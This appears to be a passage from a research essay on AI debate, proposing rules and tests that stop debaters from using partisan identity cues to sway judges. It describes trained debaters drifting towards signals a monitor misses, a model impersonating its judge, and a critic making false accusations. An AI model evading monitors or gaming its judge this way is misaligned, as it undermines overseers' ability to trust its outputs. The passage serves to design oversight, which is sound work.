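On many issues, a debater's position alone signals a party. A debater who argues for abortion rights will sound like a Democrat to most Americans, and rewording can't change that without changing the argument. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is impossible and describes ways to approximate it, such as stating openly which viewpoint an answer takes. When the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro to adopt a viewpoint, it did this in 93% of its answers. Debate organizers can do something similar by telling the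 judge that a coin toss assigned the sides.

The rules can still remove any identity signals a debater adds to its position. They would help most on new issues such as AI licensing, where each party is divided and a debater's position reveals little about its party. If licensing became as partisan as abortion, the rules would protect the judge much less.

Another objection is that a debater rewarded for winning will drift towards signals the monitor misses. Suppose a signal raises its chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 56%, and the debater forfeits whenever the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share *q* of these signals, the debater wins (1 − *q*) × 0.56 of its debates, so the signal stops paying when

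*q* > 1 − 0.50 / 0.56 ≈ 0.11.

To deter a strong cue that would win 77% of otherwise even debates, the monitor has to catch 35% of its uses. Even a mediocre monitor can therefore deter signals it has been trained to recognise. But *q* is zero for a phrase it has not learned to recognise, so training will favour that phrase even if the debater isn't trying to evade detection.

Telling the judge to resist identity signals is not enough. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to impersonate the judge even though the judge was told to ignore persuasive language. Debaters could help the monitor by reporting each other's breaches, but a false report should carry the same penalty as a breach. Otherwise debaters may learn to make false accusations, as the critic in that experiment did. Developers should also have fresh readers audit the debates, and keep their judgments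 out of the reward so that debaters can't learn to satisfy these readers.

The most serious problem with banning endorsements is that it hides facts a sensible judge would want. In mathematics, Kenton and colleagues could tell their judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. A policy debate has no proofs that could replace trust, so its judge may need endorsements.

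The checked record resolves much of this objection, because the judge can learn more from a full list of positions than from an endorsement that a debater picked. But the list would still give her a party cue. To address this, she could give two verdicts, one after the speeches and one after seeing the record. Only the first would count towards the debaters' reward, so training would not favour endorsements. The second would guide the decision, and the gap between the two would show how much the endorsements influenced her.

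### A standard that developers could test

Developers could compare these rules by measuring how much identity gets through and how much it affects verdicts.

For the first measure, readers who know the debater's assigned side would guess its party. An AI system has no party, so researchers could keep the side fixed, tell the debater at random that the judge is a Republican or a Democrat, and count a guess as correct if it matches the judge's party. The side is the same in both cases, so it can't help readers guess. Any accuracy above 50% comes from what the debater added to suit the judge.

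This test would miss a debater that sounded Republican to everyone. A second group of readers should therefore guess the debater's party from its position alone. If 55% of them answer "Republican", compared with 75% of those who read the speech, the speech has raised the share by 20 percentage points.

The readers should include people from both parties, who may recognise different codes, as well as AI models if an AI will judge. A reasonable first limit would be 55% accuracy, since that is about as much as the phrase "American people" revealed about a speaker in Congress in 2007–2008. Measuring accuracy to within two percentage points would take about

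0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

independent guesses.

The second measure is how often verdicts change when researchers swap the party labels. AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so researchers have to subtract those changes. Desai and colleagues made a similar comparison when they replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. Three leading models changed at most four of their verdicts on whether a human or an AI had written a text, no more than when they judged the original again. If an AI judge changed 9% of its verdicts after a party swap and 6% after a rerun with the same labels, the swap would account for about three verdicts in a hundred.

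With human judges, researchers would have to compare separate groups, which shows only the net effect. If the swap moved 4% of verdicts towards a debater and 4% away, the groups' overall verdicts would look the same, so results should be reported separately for judges from each party.

Some of the rules leave no label to swap, so researchers could instead write two versions of a speech with the same arguments, one in each party's vocabulary, and put both through the rewriter or the monitor before the judge reads them. A limit of two changed verdicts in a hundred, beyond those that change on a rerun anyway, would be strict enough to rule out the 56% cue in the earlier example.

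A debater could meet both limits by writing almost nothing, so developers should also test the rules on questions with known answers and reject any that make judges noticeably less accurate.
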